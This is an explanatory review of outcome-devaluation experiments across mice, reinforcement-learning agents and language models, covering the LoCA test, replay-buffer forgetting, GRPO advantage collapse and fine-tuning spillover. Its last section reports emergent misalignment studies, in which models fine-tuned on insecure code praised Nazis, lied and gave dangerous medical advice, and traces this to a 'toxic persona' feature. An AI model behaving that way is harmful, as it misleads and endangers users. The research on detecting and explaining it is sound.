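This kind of learner can't find the better door by itself. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025), mice went to a left or right port depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine release in the rear of the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, tracked how unexpected the animal's movement was given the sound. It did not change significantly when rewards were larger or smaller than usual. Stimulating the release as mice moved to one side made them more likely to choose that side later in the session.

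In the simulations, an agent with only this signal kept choosing at random, because the signal reinforced left and right equally. Once a reward-driven system had begun to pick the correct side, the repetition signal sped up learning and later took over control. Greenstreet and colleagues note that such models predict insensitivity to outcome devaluation, but they did not devalue an outcome. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* proposes a similar arrangement, in which the habit system learns to predict the actions that a goal-directed system chooses. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also describes a tendency in people to repeat actions, which doesn't depend directly on past rewards.

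An extinction test can't distinguish a value-free habit from an outdated stored value, because the agent keeps choosing A in both cases. The two differ once learning resumes and the agent receives the lower reward. Two more trips through door A would lower the stored value to 1.575 and produce a switch, but they would strengthen a habit. Miller and colleagues simulated an agent whose rewards for two actions reversed after 1,000 trials. The reward-driven part of the agent adjusted soon afterwards, but the habit continued to favor the old action until the agent had consistently chosen the new one. If a replayed step counts as a repetition, replay that lowers Q(A) would also strengthen the habit of taking A.

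Similarly, training a network to imitate recorded actions raises the probability of those actions, whatever their outcomes. A language model trained on many transcripts in which someone picks door A may therefore pick it without having learned anything about the value of O1.

### What a gradient step does to an untrained input

In the agents described so far, changing one stored value did not change the others. In a network with shared weights, training one output can also change outputs that were not trained, and a short calculation gives the approximate change.

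Write f(x) for the network's output for input x, θ for its weights, and L for the loss, the error that training reduces. Training on a single input x′ moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The number η sets the size of the step. For a small step, the output for some other input x changes by roughly its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, Δf(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ. Substituting the first formula into this one gives

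$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\,K(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}, \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

K is the dot product of two lists of numbers, which record how much each weight affects the output for x and for x′. K is zero if the two outputs depend on different weights, so training on x′ doesn't change f(x), and large if they depend on the same weights in the same way, so f(x) moves with f(x′). *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives a version for networks that output probabilities and describes K as a measure of how similar the two inputs are to the model. In its example, training a network to label an image of a handwritten 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for similar-looking images of a 9, but has little effect on images that look different.

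The formula is exact in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of features, f(x) = θ · φ(x), and the gradient is the feature vector φ(x). Suppose every feature vector has length 1, so the overlap K is 1 between an input and itself and between −1 and 1 for any pair. Let the overlap with room 1 be 0.7 for door A, perhaps because both have blue walls, and 0 for door B.

With a squared-error loss, ½(f − 1)², the loss gradient in room 1 starts at 4 − 1 = 3. Each step lowers the value of room 1 by η times the remaining error and lowers the value of A by 0.7 times as much. By the time the value of room 1 has fallen from 4 to 1, the value of A has fallen by 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, to 3.6 − 2.1 = 1.5. This is below 1.8, so the agent switches to B, and π(A) falls to 0.38.

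This is a direct overwrite, because the calculation never used the fact that A leads to room 1. An experimenter who saw only the switch could easily mistake it for downstream sensitivity, especially because replaying the step twice gives almost the same π(A).

If B also has an overlap of 0.7, both values fall by 2.1. A ends up at 1.5 and B at −0.3, and the agent prefers A as strongly as before. The agent switches to B only if A's overlap exceeds B's by more than 0.6, because A started 1.8 ahead and room 1's value fell by 3. Measuring each action by itself would show that A had become much less attractive, but the agent's choice between the two doors would not.

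The table gives the results for the original layout and for a second set of agents that learned the task with the doors swapped, so that B leads to O1. The overlaps are the same in both, since swapping the doors doesn't change how they look.

| What changes the values | A | B | π(A) | A, doors swapped | B, doors swapped | π(A), doors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (stored values, no overlap) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.05 |
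| Lookahead or successor representation | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Two replays of the step into room 1 | 1.575 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 1.8 | 1.575 | 0.59 |
| Overlap of 0.7 with A only | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.38 | −0.3 | 3.6 | below 0.01 |
| Overlap of 0.7 with both doors | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.95 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

The effects of replay and of overlap with A are nearly impossible to tell apart in the original layout. With the doors swapped, replay raises π(A) from 0.05 to 0.59, while overlap lowers it below 0.05.

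### Overlap that the route itself creates

A large K between door A and room 1 doesn't always mean a direct overwrite. Russek and colleagues point out that the successor representation is a linear model in which the features of each state are its counts of future visits. The feature list for door A contains 0.9 for room 1, and the list for room 1 contains 1 for itself. Their dot product is 0.9, so lowering room 1 by 3 lowers A by 2.7, from 3.6 to 0.9. This is the same switch as before, described as an effect of overlapping features. But the features overlap because the agent learned that A leads to room 1, and in agents trained with the doors swapped, B would overlap with room 1 instead.

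Measuring K in a trained network therefore can't settle which explanation is right, and the experimenter still has to swap the doors.

In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) trained networks on recorded play from three Atari games and measured how an update for one moment affected the error at moments up to 30 steps earlier or later. When the targets came from an already trained network or from the rewards that had actually followed, an update also tended to reduce the error at moments within about ten steps. With Q-learning, a form of TD learning in which the network's own estimates serve as targets, this effect was more than ten times smaller. It was slightly negative with some optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes.

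Neighboring moments in a game both look alike and follow each other, so these measurements can't distinguish the two kinds of overlap. They do suggest that the training method affects how far the effects of retraining room 1 spread. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents trained by TD learning in games with frequent rewards tend to behave more like tables, in which each update affects few other states. Such an agent would be more likely to keep choosing A, but the low overlap would also protect it from a direct overwrite.

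The formula holds only for one small step of plain gradient descent, and K can change as the weights do. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that popular optimizers, which carry momentum over from earlier steps or adjust the step size for each weight, can produce changes very different from those the dot products imply. It therefore measures the change in the output directly, and an experimenter could do the same by taking one retraining step on room 1 and recording π(A) before and after. St-Arnaud (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extends the formula from single steps to a full course of TD training, for networks with far more weights than they need.

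An overlap of 0.7 is plausible for a language model. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, compared the features that two models compute for unrelated texts. The average cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling each list of features to length 1) was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. These features are only one of the two parts of K, and the other part can distinguish better between texts. But the feature part is worrying because, when features overlap positively, rewarding a word in one context raises that word more than any other in every context, and a negative reward has the reverse effect.

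Suppose a language model writes "open box A" in room 1 and "take door A" in the start room. Punishing the first answer could make the model less likely to write "A" in the start room just because the label is the same. To avoid this, an experimenter should give boxes and doors unrelated names and vary the names across copies of the model. Researchers have measured many cases in which fine-tuning a language model changed behavior it wasn't trained on, and shared words are only one possible cause.

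### When retraining leaves the policy alone

Retraining can also fail to change the agent at all, especially with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions without necessarily estimating their values. The simplest, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward r that followed it. Most versions first subtract a baseline b, the reward the agent expects on average. An action then becomes more likely only if the difference r − b, called the advantage, is positive.

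Now suppose O1 is unavoidable in room 1. The agent can open the box with its left hand or its right hand, and either way it gets 1. Averaged over the agent's choices, the push on the weights is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,(1-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a) = (1-b)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the weights. A single episode can still move the policy. At first the baseline is 4, left over from the original training, so the advantage is −3 and the agent becomes less inclined to use whichever hand it just used. These pushes cancel on average, and they disappear as the baseline falls to 1. The reward has dropped by three quarters, and the policy has received no lasting push.

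The policy in the start room might change anyway. If the same weights compute both the policy and the baseline, learning a lower baseline in room 1 can alter π(A). Replaying the step through door A would also push π(A) down, because the start room's baseline is 0.95 × 3.6 + 0.05 × 1.8 = 3.51 and the step is now worth only 0.9, an advantage of −2.61.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models, runs into the same problem by another route. It has the model attempt a prompt several times and takes the baseline from that group:

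$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If every attempt earns 1, every numerator is 0, so GRPO sets the advantages to 0 and the reward has no effect on the weights. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual training curves look stable while this happens, so an experimenter might believe that the devaluation had run normally. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only the KL penalty, if the setup includes one, still acts on the model. This penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, which here would be one that still valued O1.

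Lowering every reward from 4 to 1 produces no update even without the division by the standard deviation. In the version that *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes, the update scales with the spread of rewards, which remains zero. The consumption check from the animal experiments also fails, because an agent with no alternative to opening the box can't show that it has become less inclined to open it.

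*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several proposed remedies, mainly for problems that a model always solves or always fails. One method detects groups with identical rewards and samples new ones, which doesn't help if every possible group has identical rewards. Another calculates advantages from the model's uncertainty about each word. This would change the policy for reasons unrelated to the lower value of O1, making the later test harder to interpret.

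*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) examines a third remedy, comparing each attempt with a fixed reference instead of the group average. When all G attempts in a group fail, the resulting update is proportional to the gradient of (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of success on one attempt. This works when the model could have succeeded but was unlucky. If nothing the agent does in room 1 can avoid O1, p is 0 whatever the weights are, so the gradient is still zero.

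Retraining therefore needs episodes whose rewards differ because of what the agent did. One solution is to include a second box in room 1, with a reward of 1.5, from the start of the original training, when the agent would have ignored it in favor of O1. During retraining, a group of four attempts might include two that open the first box for 1 and two that open the second for 1.5. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are −1 for the first box and +1 for the second, and the agent learns to leave O1 alone.

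If the second reward were 2, room 1 would be worth as much as room 2, and the agent would have no reason to avoid door A. At 1.5, door A is worth at most 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so B is still the better choice. Even then, the policy has only learned to prefer one box to the other. A network trained this way has no obvious place to store the reward of O1, although it may have formed its own estimate. If it hasn't, π(A) can fall only through overlap.

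Penalizing one response can strengthen another that the experimenter also wanted to weaken. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect" in networks whose output probabilities must add up to 1. When training pushes down an unlikely output, most of the freed probability goes to the output that was already most likely. Suppose a language model, asked about O1, has a 90% chance of giving mild praise, 8% of a neutral answer and 2% of extravagant praise. To devalue O1, the experimenter penalizes the extravagant praise. If the three answers share no weights, one step of size 1 on the model's raw scores reduces extravagant praise to 0.3%, but the neutral answer also drops, to about 4%, and mild praise rises to 96%.

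Ren and Sutherland find that this effect is strongest when the model was already unlikely to give the penalized response, which is often the case when the examples come from people or other models. It would be safer to penalize the mild praise that the model actually gives, and ideally to train it on the neutral answer as well.

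## Do deep reinforcement learning agents redirect their behaviour when only the outcome is retrained?

Deep reinforcement learning agents mostly do not redirect their behaviour when only the outcome is retrained, unless researchers change which past experience the agents train on. These agents use neural networks to store their policies, their values or a model of their surroundings. The main evidence comes from the LoCA test. Several well-known agents with a learned model failed it, although they should do well because the model contains the route to the outcome.

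### The LoCA test

The LoCA environment has two end points, T1 and T2. In the first phase, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. In the second, T1 gives only 1, and the agent retrains inside a closed zone around T1. The experimenter then freezes the agent's weights and replay buffer and places it outside that zone. If the agent has redirected its behavior, it heads for T2.

T1 corresponds to O1, and the moves towards T1 from outside the zone are the upstream actions. The agent can reach the outcome in these trials, unlike in an extinction test, but it can't learn from the reward because learning is switched off.

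Inside the zone, heading for T1 is still the best policy, because a reward of 1 is better than none. The agent's behavior there need not change, so the consumption check from the animal experiments doesn't work. Researchers instead look at the reward that the agent's model predicts for T1. Because the best policy inside the zone stays the same, the second phase would also have little lasting effect on an agent trained purely by policy gradients, as happened with the unavoidable box in room 1.

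### Counting the extra training

Van Seijen and colleagues first ran the test in a grid of 25 by 4 cells. During the third phase, the retraining across the whole grid, they paused regularly to release the agent from the middle of the grid ten times, and recorded the fraction f of those episodes in which it reached T2 within 40 steps. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta,$$

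where Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If an agent takes a test every 1,000 steps and scores 0, then 0.5, then 1 from there on, its regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500. An agent that already redirected during the second phase scores 1 from the first test and has a regret of 0.

The table gives results, in thousands of steps, for agents that store their knowledge in lookup tables. Q-learning and Sarsa are TD methods without a map. This version of Sarsa also spreads each error back over the steps that led to it. The other two agents learn a map and use it to recalculate stored values after every move, either for all states or only for the current state.

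| Agent | Regret without earlier training | LoCA regret | LoCA regret, learning rate cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 | – |
| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 | 134.82 |
| Map, updates one state | 10.25 | 1.72 | 1.87 |
| Map, full planning | 7.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Full planning had a LoCA regret of 0 even with slow learning, because its map was complete before the test began. The test also distinguished agents that performed similarly in ordinary training. When van Seijen and colleagues added an irrelevant variable that multiplied the number of states by five, the full planner learned the task from scratch about as slowly as Sarsa (32.98 against 30.09), but its LoCA regret stayed at 0.

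They then tested MuZero, an agent that had achieved the best results on Atari games by searching ahead in a model it had learned. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to build up speed to climb a hill. The cart reached T1 at the top of the hill and T2 by nearly stopping at the bottom. Close to the top, every action pushed the cart forward, so it always reached T1.

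MuZero's lowest regret was 2.24, compared with 7.30 for Sarsa. Its regret in the other reported settings ranged up to 6.12, depending largely on how widely the search explored. So retraining near T1 alone was not enough even for the best version. PlaNet, another agent, never learned the original task, probably because reaching an end point took 80 to 120 steps and PlaNet had previously managed tasks of 10 to 15. Its failure is therefore not evidence about how it responds to devaluation.

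### Why the regret measure was replaced

A regret of 2.24 is hard to interpret because, as Wan and colleagues pointed out, it depends on where the test episodes start and how long the agent has to reach T2. In an environment with random slips, even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at the wrong end point, so it can't score 0. The original results also illustrate Wan and colleagues' objection that retraining everywhere helps agents that don't plan. With ten times as many states, the agent that updated one state at a time had a regret of 15.67, slightly worse than ordinary Sarsa, even though it had a map and Sarsa did not.

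The 2022 version compares the agent's average reward in frozen tests with the best achievable under the current rewards. Wan and colleagues call an agent adaptive if it comes close to the best in both of the first two phases, and non-adaptive if it does so only in the first. They don't classify agents that never learned the original task. They kept the third phase as an optional check for agents that can't adjust to any change, for example because their learning rate has shrunk to almost nothing.

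This measure is cruder, but it no longer counts fast relearning as planning. Like the old one, it doesn't show what an agent does when it fails, and some of the failures are odd.

### Turning away from T1 without going to T2

In a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction, Wan and colleagues compared three agents that all had a map and had learned the original task about equally well. Only one redirected its behaviour when the reward at T1 was lowered. After each move, it recalculated the stored value of a randomly chosen state, so the lower reward gradually affected values throughout the grid.

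An almost identical agent recalculated only the value of the state it was in. It stayed inside the zone throughout the second phase, so the values outside never changed. When tested elsewhere, it stopped going to T1 but didn't go to T2 either. It mostly moved back and forth, earning nothing. Sarsa kept going to T1 and earned 1 each time, so its average reward was higher than that of the agent whose behaviour had changed.

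The two-room case shows how this can happen. In the layout with a corridor between door A and room 1, suppose the agent can turn back. After retraining, one step of lookahead from the start room still gives 3.24 for A and 1.62 for B, so the agent takes door A. From the corridor, going on is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but going back is worth 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 because the start room keeps its old stored value of 3.24. The agent therefore returns to the start room. With learning switched off, the stored values don't change, so it takes door A again and repeats the loop until the episode runs out of time.

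An experimenter could draw three different conclusions about this agent, depending on what they measured. If they recorded only its choice of door, they would see no effect of devaluation. If they counted the episodes in which it reached O1, they would see a drop from all of them to none and might call the agent goal-directed. If they measured total reward, they would find that it earned less than an agent that had ignored the devaluation. The devaluation affected one untrained action, going on from the corridor, but not the choice of door.

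A drop in visits to the devalued outcome is therefore weak evidence that an agent has redirected its behaviour. The test should include a better alternative and measure whether the agent reaches it.

The remaining agent wandered because its map contained no usable route to T2 from most of the grid. The map recorded where the agent tended to be two moves after each action, with the second move chosen by its policy at the time. During the original training, the agent would usually have followed a step towards T2 with a step back towards T1, so in the map, a step towards T2 leads back to where the agent started. The retraining around T1 did not correct this. An outdated successor representation has a similar weakness.

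Van Seijen and colleagues had already found that extending the map's predictions from one step to five lowered regret when learning the task from scratch, from 42.98 to 34.51, but raised LoCA regret from 1.68 to 34.77. A design that speeds up ordinary learning can therefore make an agent much worse at responding to devaluation.

Wan and colleagues suspected that MuZero's dependence on its old policy hurt it in the same way. They also blame its stored values. MuZero saves a target value for each state it visits and later trains its value network on these targets. For states outside the zone, the targets still reflect a reward of 4 at T1, and MuZero does not recalculate them during the second phase. Replaying the step through door A lowered Q(A) in the Dyna agent because each replay used the current value of room 1. In MuZero, replay may instead preserve the old preference. Both explanations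 are inferences from the algorithm's design and from simpler agents.

### Old rewards or lost knowledge

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see next and what reward it will get. PlaNet searches through predicted futures before each move, while DreamerV2 uses them to train another network, the actor, which then chooses moves without searching.

Wan and colleagues tested both agents on Reacher, in which a jointed arm has to hold its tip on a target for as much of a 1,000-step episode as possible. The agents saw only images. The researchers put T1 and T2 in opposite corners and a one-way boundary around T1. Both agents store their experience in a large replay buffer. When the reward changed, the researchers kept the buffer's old contents in some runs and, in others, cleared them and started again with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither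 agent redirected its behaviour in either case, even with the best settings from a search.

When they kept the old contents, the world model predicted too high a reward for T1. A later study put the prediction at about 2.5. A network that minimizes squared error on an even mix of old 4s and new 1s would predict exactly 2.5. T1 still looks like the better target as long as the prediction is above 2, and the prediction falls below 2 only when more than two thirds of the T1 examples are new.

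An agent that keeps going to T1 for this reason doesn't have a habit in the sense used here, because it is acting on a value that the experimenter failed to lower. Adams's rats, by contrast, refused the food when they got it again. The old experience still did harm in the third phase, when the agents could explore the whole environment. DreamerV2 kept going to T1 even after much longer training.

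Clearing the buffer corrected the prediction for T1 but caused catastrophic forgetting elsewhere, including of the reward at T2. Wan and colleagues describe this as a dilemma, because keeping old experience preserves the outdated reward, while discarding that experience erases the knowledge the agent needs to go anywhere else.

They avoided the dilemma in Mountain Car by replacing neural networks with a modified version of linear Dyna. It represents each state with a few active features that few other states share, so learning near T1 hardly affects predictions elsewhere. It came close to the best possible reward in the second phase, even when half of the moves were random. The low overlap also makes a direct overwrite unlikely, so this is one of the clearer cases of a lower value spreading along a learned route.

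The original linear Dyna failed the same test because it planned from combinations of features that didn't correspond to any real state. Wan and colleagues had it plan from states it had visited. When they replaced the features with neural networks, the agent failed again, even with the best buffer size they found. If the second phase went on long enough, the agent completely forgot the reward at T2.

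### Forgetting only nearby experience

In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) changed which old experience the replay buffer discards. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest step when it is full, but theirs drops the oldest step that took place near the new one. New experience at T1 therefore replaces old experience at T1, and steps from the rest of the environment stay in the buffer.

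The agent first moves at random while a separate network learns which states are near each other. The network learns to give similar codes to states one action apart and different codes to other states. The researchers then freeze this network. For each new step, the buffer finds the stored steps whose codes are close enough to the new step's code, and removes the oldest of them if there are too many.

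In Mountain Car, a neural version of Dyna with this buffer came close to the best possible reward in the second phase. The buffer stored about 30,000 steps, while the best ordinary buffer stored 4.5 million and still failed. Reservoir sampling, a standard method that keeps a random selection of everything the agent has experienced, also failed because it keeps outdated rewards and experience from the zone gradually replaces the rest.

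The researchers saw something similar in a small grid world with image inputs. The grid world had 256 possible states, and the agent needed about 25,600 stored steps to redirect successfully. Agents with ordinary buffers of 900,000 or 1.8 million steps also came close to the best reward for a while, then got worse. They did well while the buffer held more new T1 rewards than old ones and still had enough experience from elsewhere, but later they forgot the rest of the environment. An experimenter who tested such an agent only once could find it either goal-directed or badly damaged, depending on when they froze it, so they should test at several points during retraining.

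PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, and deleting single steps would break them up. The researchers therefore kept the sequences and blanked out the outdated rewards. This closely fits the purpose of devaluation because the network still learns from the old experience where actions lead, but no longer learns what the outcome used to be worth. DreamerV2 then predicted a reward of about 1 for T1. Both agents earned close to the best possible reward in Reacher, and DreamerV2 also did so in a version where the targets moved between episodes.

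These tasks are small. In Reacher, the agent needs only about 25 moves to reach a target, it can explore the environment well enough by moving randomly, and only the reward changes. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues caution that a longer route might also require better planning, which their buffer doesn't provide.

### Separate models for separate regions

Even with the right experience in its buffer, an agent can train on it in the wrong proportions. During the second phase, the agent collects many steps with a reward of 1, and random batches from the buffer can skew its model towards those steps. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, addressed this by dividing the environment into regions, each with its own model and stored experience.

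Their agent groups states by reward and consistently settled on three regions, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. When a reward doesn't fit what the agent has seen before, it identifies the region the reward came from, discards the old experience there and retrains only that region's model. A more efficient design shares one network between the regions and gives each its own output for predicting reward. After the reward changes, the agent freezes the whole world model except for the output that needs correcting.

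Alver and colleagues added this to Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer. All three redirected their behaviour, and they learned much faster than with the local-forgetting buffer. Using three full models took three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent, while the more efficient design took about the same as one. The results were similar when they added random noise to every reward, and when they also made the zone around T1 slippery in the second phase.

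Freezing the rest of the world model is a strong safeguard, because correcting the reward for T1 then can't damage the agent's predictions of where its actions lead. But the design suits this test unusually well, because only one of the environment's two rewarding places changes, and a model divided by reward can isolate that change. An outcome whose value depends on many parts of a network, as is likely in a language model, would be harder to correct this way.

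### Rehearsing the upstream actions

The successful agents never returned to the rest of the environment during the second phase, but they kept training on stored experience from it. Dyna updates its stored values on simulated moves from states there, and DreamerV2 trains its actor on imagined futures that start from stored experience. Training therefore still covered their upstream actions, even though the new experience did not include them.

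PlaNet with the local-forgetting buffer comes closer to the strict procedure. It has no stored policy for rehearsal to change, so it still has to work out each move from its predictions after the experimenter freezes it. Rehearsing old steps keeps its record of the route intact but doesn't train its choice of moves. PlaNet is therefore a better test than DreamerV2 of whether a lower value can affect an action without further training on that action.

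The LoCA procedure also has no sham retraining and no second group of agents with T1 and T2 swapped. These omissions matter less when an agent succeeds, because although shared weights could lower the value of moving towards T1 and cause a switch at a single fork, they are unlikely to make an agent reach T2 efficiently from nearly everywhere, particularly when otherwise similar agents with ordinary buffers failed. A sham group would help a great deal when an agent fails, because it would show how much performance is lost just by training in one small area.

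### Newer agents

The most recent experiments on such agents test related abilities. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) review newer methods that help agents retain what they learned on earlier tasks. They conclude that this work has not yet established whether an agent that keeps learning can correct outdated knowledge while preserving what is still true. They also take the 2022 LoCA results to show that having a world model and planning with it are not enough for this. The later successes with modified buffers fit that reading, since they changed only the treatment of old experience, not the planning method.

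*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar dilemma in DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2. The researchers changed how a simulated walking body responded to the agent's actions but kept the reward the same. Training only on the latest 10,000 steps, or about 20 episodes, helped after a permanent change but hurt when the old conditions kept returning. When nothing changed, an agent trained this way scored 735, compared with 936 for one that kept its older experience.

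That last comparison serves as a control, like sham fine-tuning. Discarding experience lowered the agent's score by more than a fifth even though there was no change to adapt to, so the same loss after a devaluation would not show that the agent is sensitive to the outcome. All the agents within a run branched from the same saved checkpoint. Schulz and Scheuber recommend that when an experiment measures learning, the control copy should share the stored experience and the running statistics of the training procedure. Otherwise, a difference between the copies could come from the procedure rather than from what happened to the agent.

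An agent with a correct world model may still behave incorrectly. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in turn and kept all of its experience. In all three runs, performance on the second task fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6. But the world model still distinguished successful steps from unrewarded ones on that task as well as when the agent first learned it. The agent's value estimates for earlier tasks also remained high.

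Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined episodes, with no new experience of the tasks. DreamerV3's usual reinforcement learning did not restore the skill in any of the three runs, and in one it also ruined performance on another task. Training the actor to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined episodes restored the skill in every run, raising scores from 0.38–0.66 to 0.85–0.92.

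No outcome lost value in this experiment, and it included only three runs of a fairly small agent. Still, it complicates the account of DreamerV2, in which the world model was at fault. An agent could predict the right reward for T1 and retain a model of the route to T2, yet have an actor that produces neither the old behaviour nor the new one. A devaluation experiment should therefore test the model's predictions separately from the actor's choices.

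An experiment could also compare planned and learned choices in one agent. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) does this with an agent that learns its reward function from demonstrations. The reward therefore changes quickly early in training. During that period, the agent succeeded about 30 percentage points more often when it acted on its planner's choices than when it acted on its learned policy alone. Once the reward settled, the policy did better. If an experimenter froze such an agent soon after devaluing O1, the planner might choose door B while the policy still chose door A.

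Further training may also fail to remove an old goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to pursue one goal and then another, and tested which objects they preferred in unfamiliar situations. The agents still valued features of the first goal, even when those features were irrelevant to the second. Training an agent to pursue O2 might therefore leave the value of O1 unchanged, so the second phase of a devaluation experiment has to give the agent O1 with its lower reward.

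## How does fine-tuning a language model spread to behaviour it was not trained on?

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change how it answers unrelated questions. This is a form of spillover, which is any effect of fine-tuning on behaviour outside the training. A model trained to dislike O1 may also become more cautious, refuse more requests or take on a different character. Any of these changes could make it less likely to take door A, even if it never learned where door A leads.

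### Insecure code

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The user hadn't asked for the hole, and the assistant didn't warn about it. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

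*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from that study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but gave the user a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misbehaviour in the original tests. The second dataset is the more informative control because the model learned to write the same insecure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that an unrequested security hole suggests malice, while vulnerable code written for a class implies nothing bad about its author.

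How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The researchers had picked the eight after seeing which questions produced interesting behaviour. An experimenter who similarly chose upstream actions after seeing which ones had changed would exaggerate the effect of a devaluation.

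The effect is also less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, then compared the two versions of each model. GPT-4o again became broadly misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs, and three others did so in one. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misbehaviour became detectable. Someone devaluing O1 should therefore stop training soon after the model's evaluation of O1 has changed, since further training may do little except change other behaviour.

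Comparing insecure with secure code matters because secure code can do some damage too. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, scored answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-behaved answers:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
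| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Qwen3 fell by 32 points after training on insecure code and by 11 after training on secure code, so about a third of the drop was unrelated to security holes. Secure code did no harm to the GPT models. The spillover that any fine-tuning would cause therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

The contrast with the teaching dataset also does not hold reliably. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset behaved well on the ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were framed as class materials, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. In Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, Nadaf found no advantage for the teaching dataset. The versions trained on it gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for those trained on ordinary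 insecure code.

Small cues in the prompt can bring out behaviour that a standard test misses. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of one part insecure code to four parts ordinary helpful chat. The model then misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions, but in 22.3% when it was told to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code it was trained on. If the examples that devalue O1 share a template with the test at the doors, the template alone may trigger the new behaviour. But a test in a completely different format might miss a real change.

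### Did the model take on a different character?

A popular explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model's persona, the kind of character it writes as. Before it becomes an assistant, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writers, some of them malicious. Training it on code with unexplained security holes may shift it towards writing as a malicious character.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a shift inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice. One feature that became more active corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model caused misbehaviour, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed misbehaviour.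 Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did much the same in four open models, where strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

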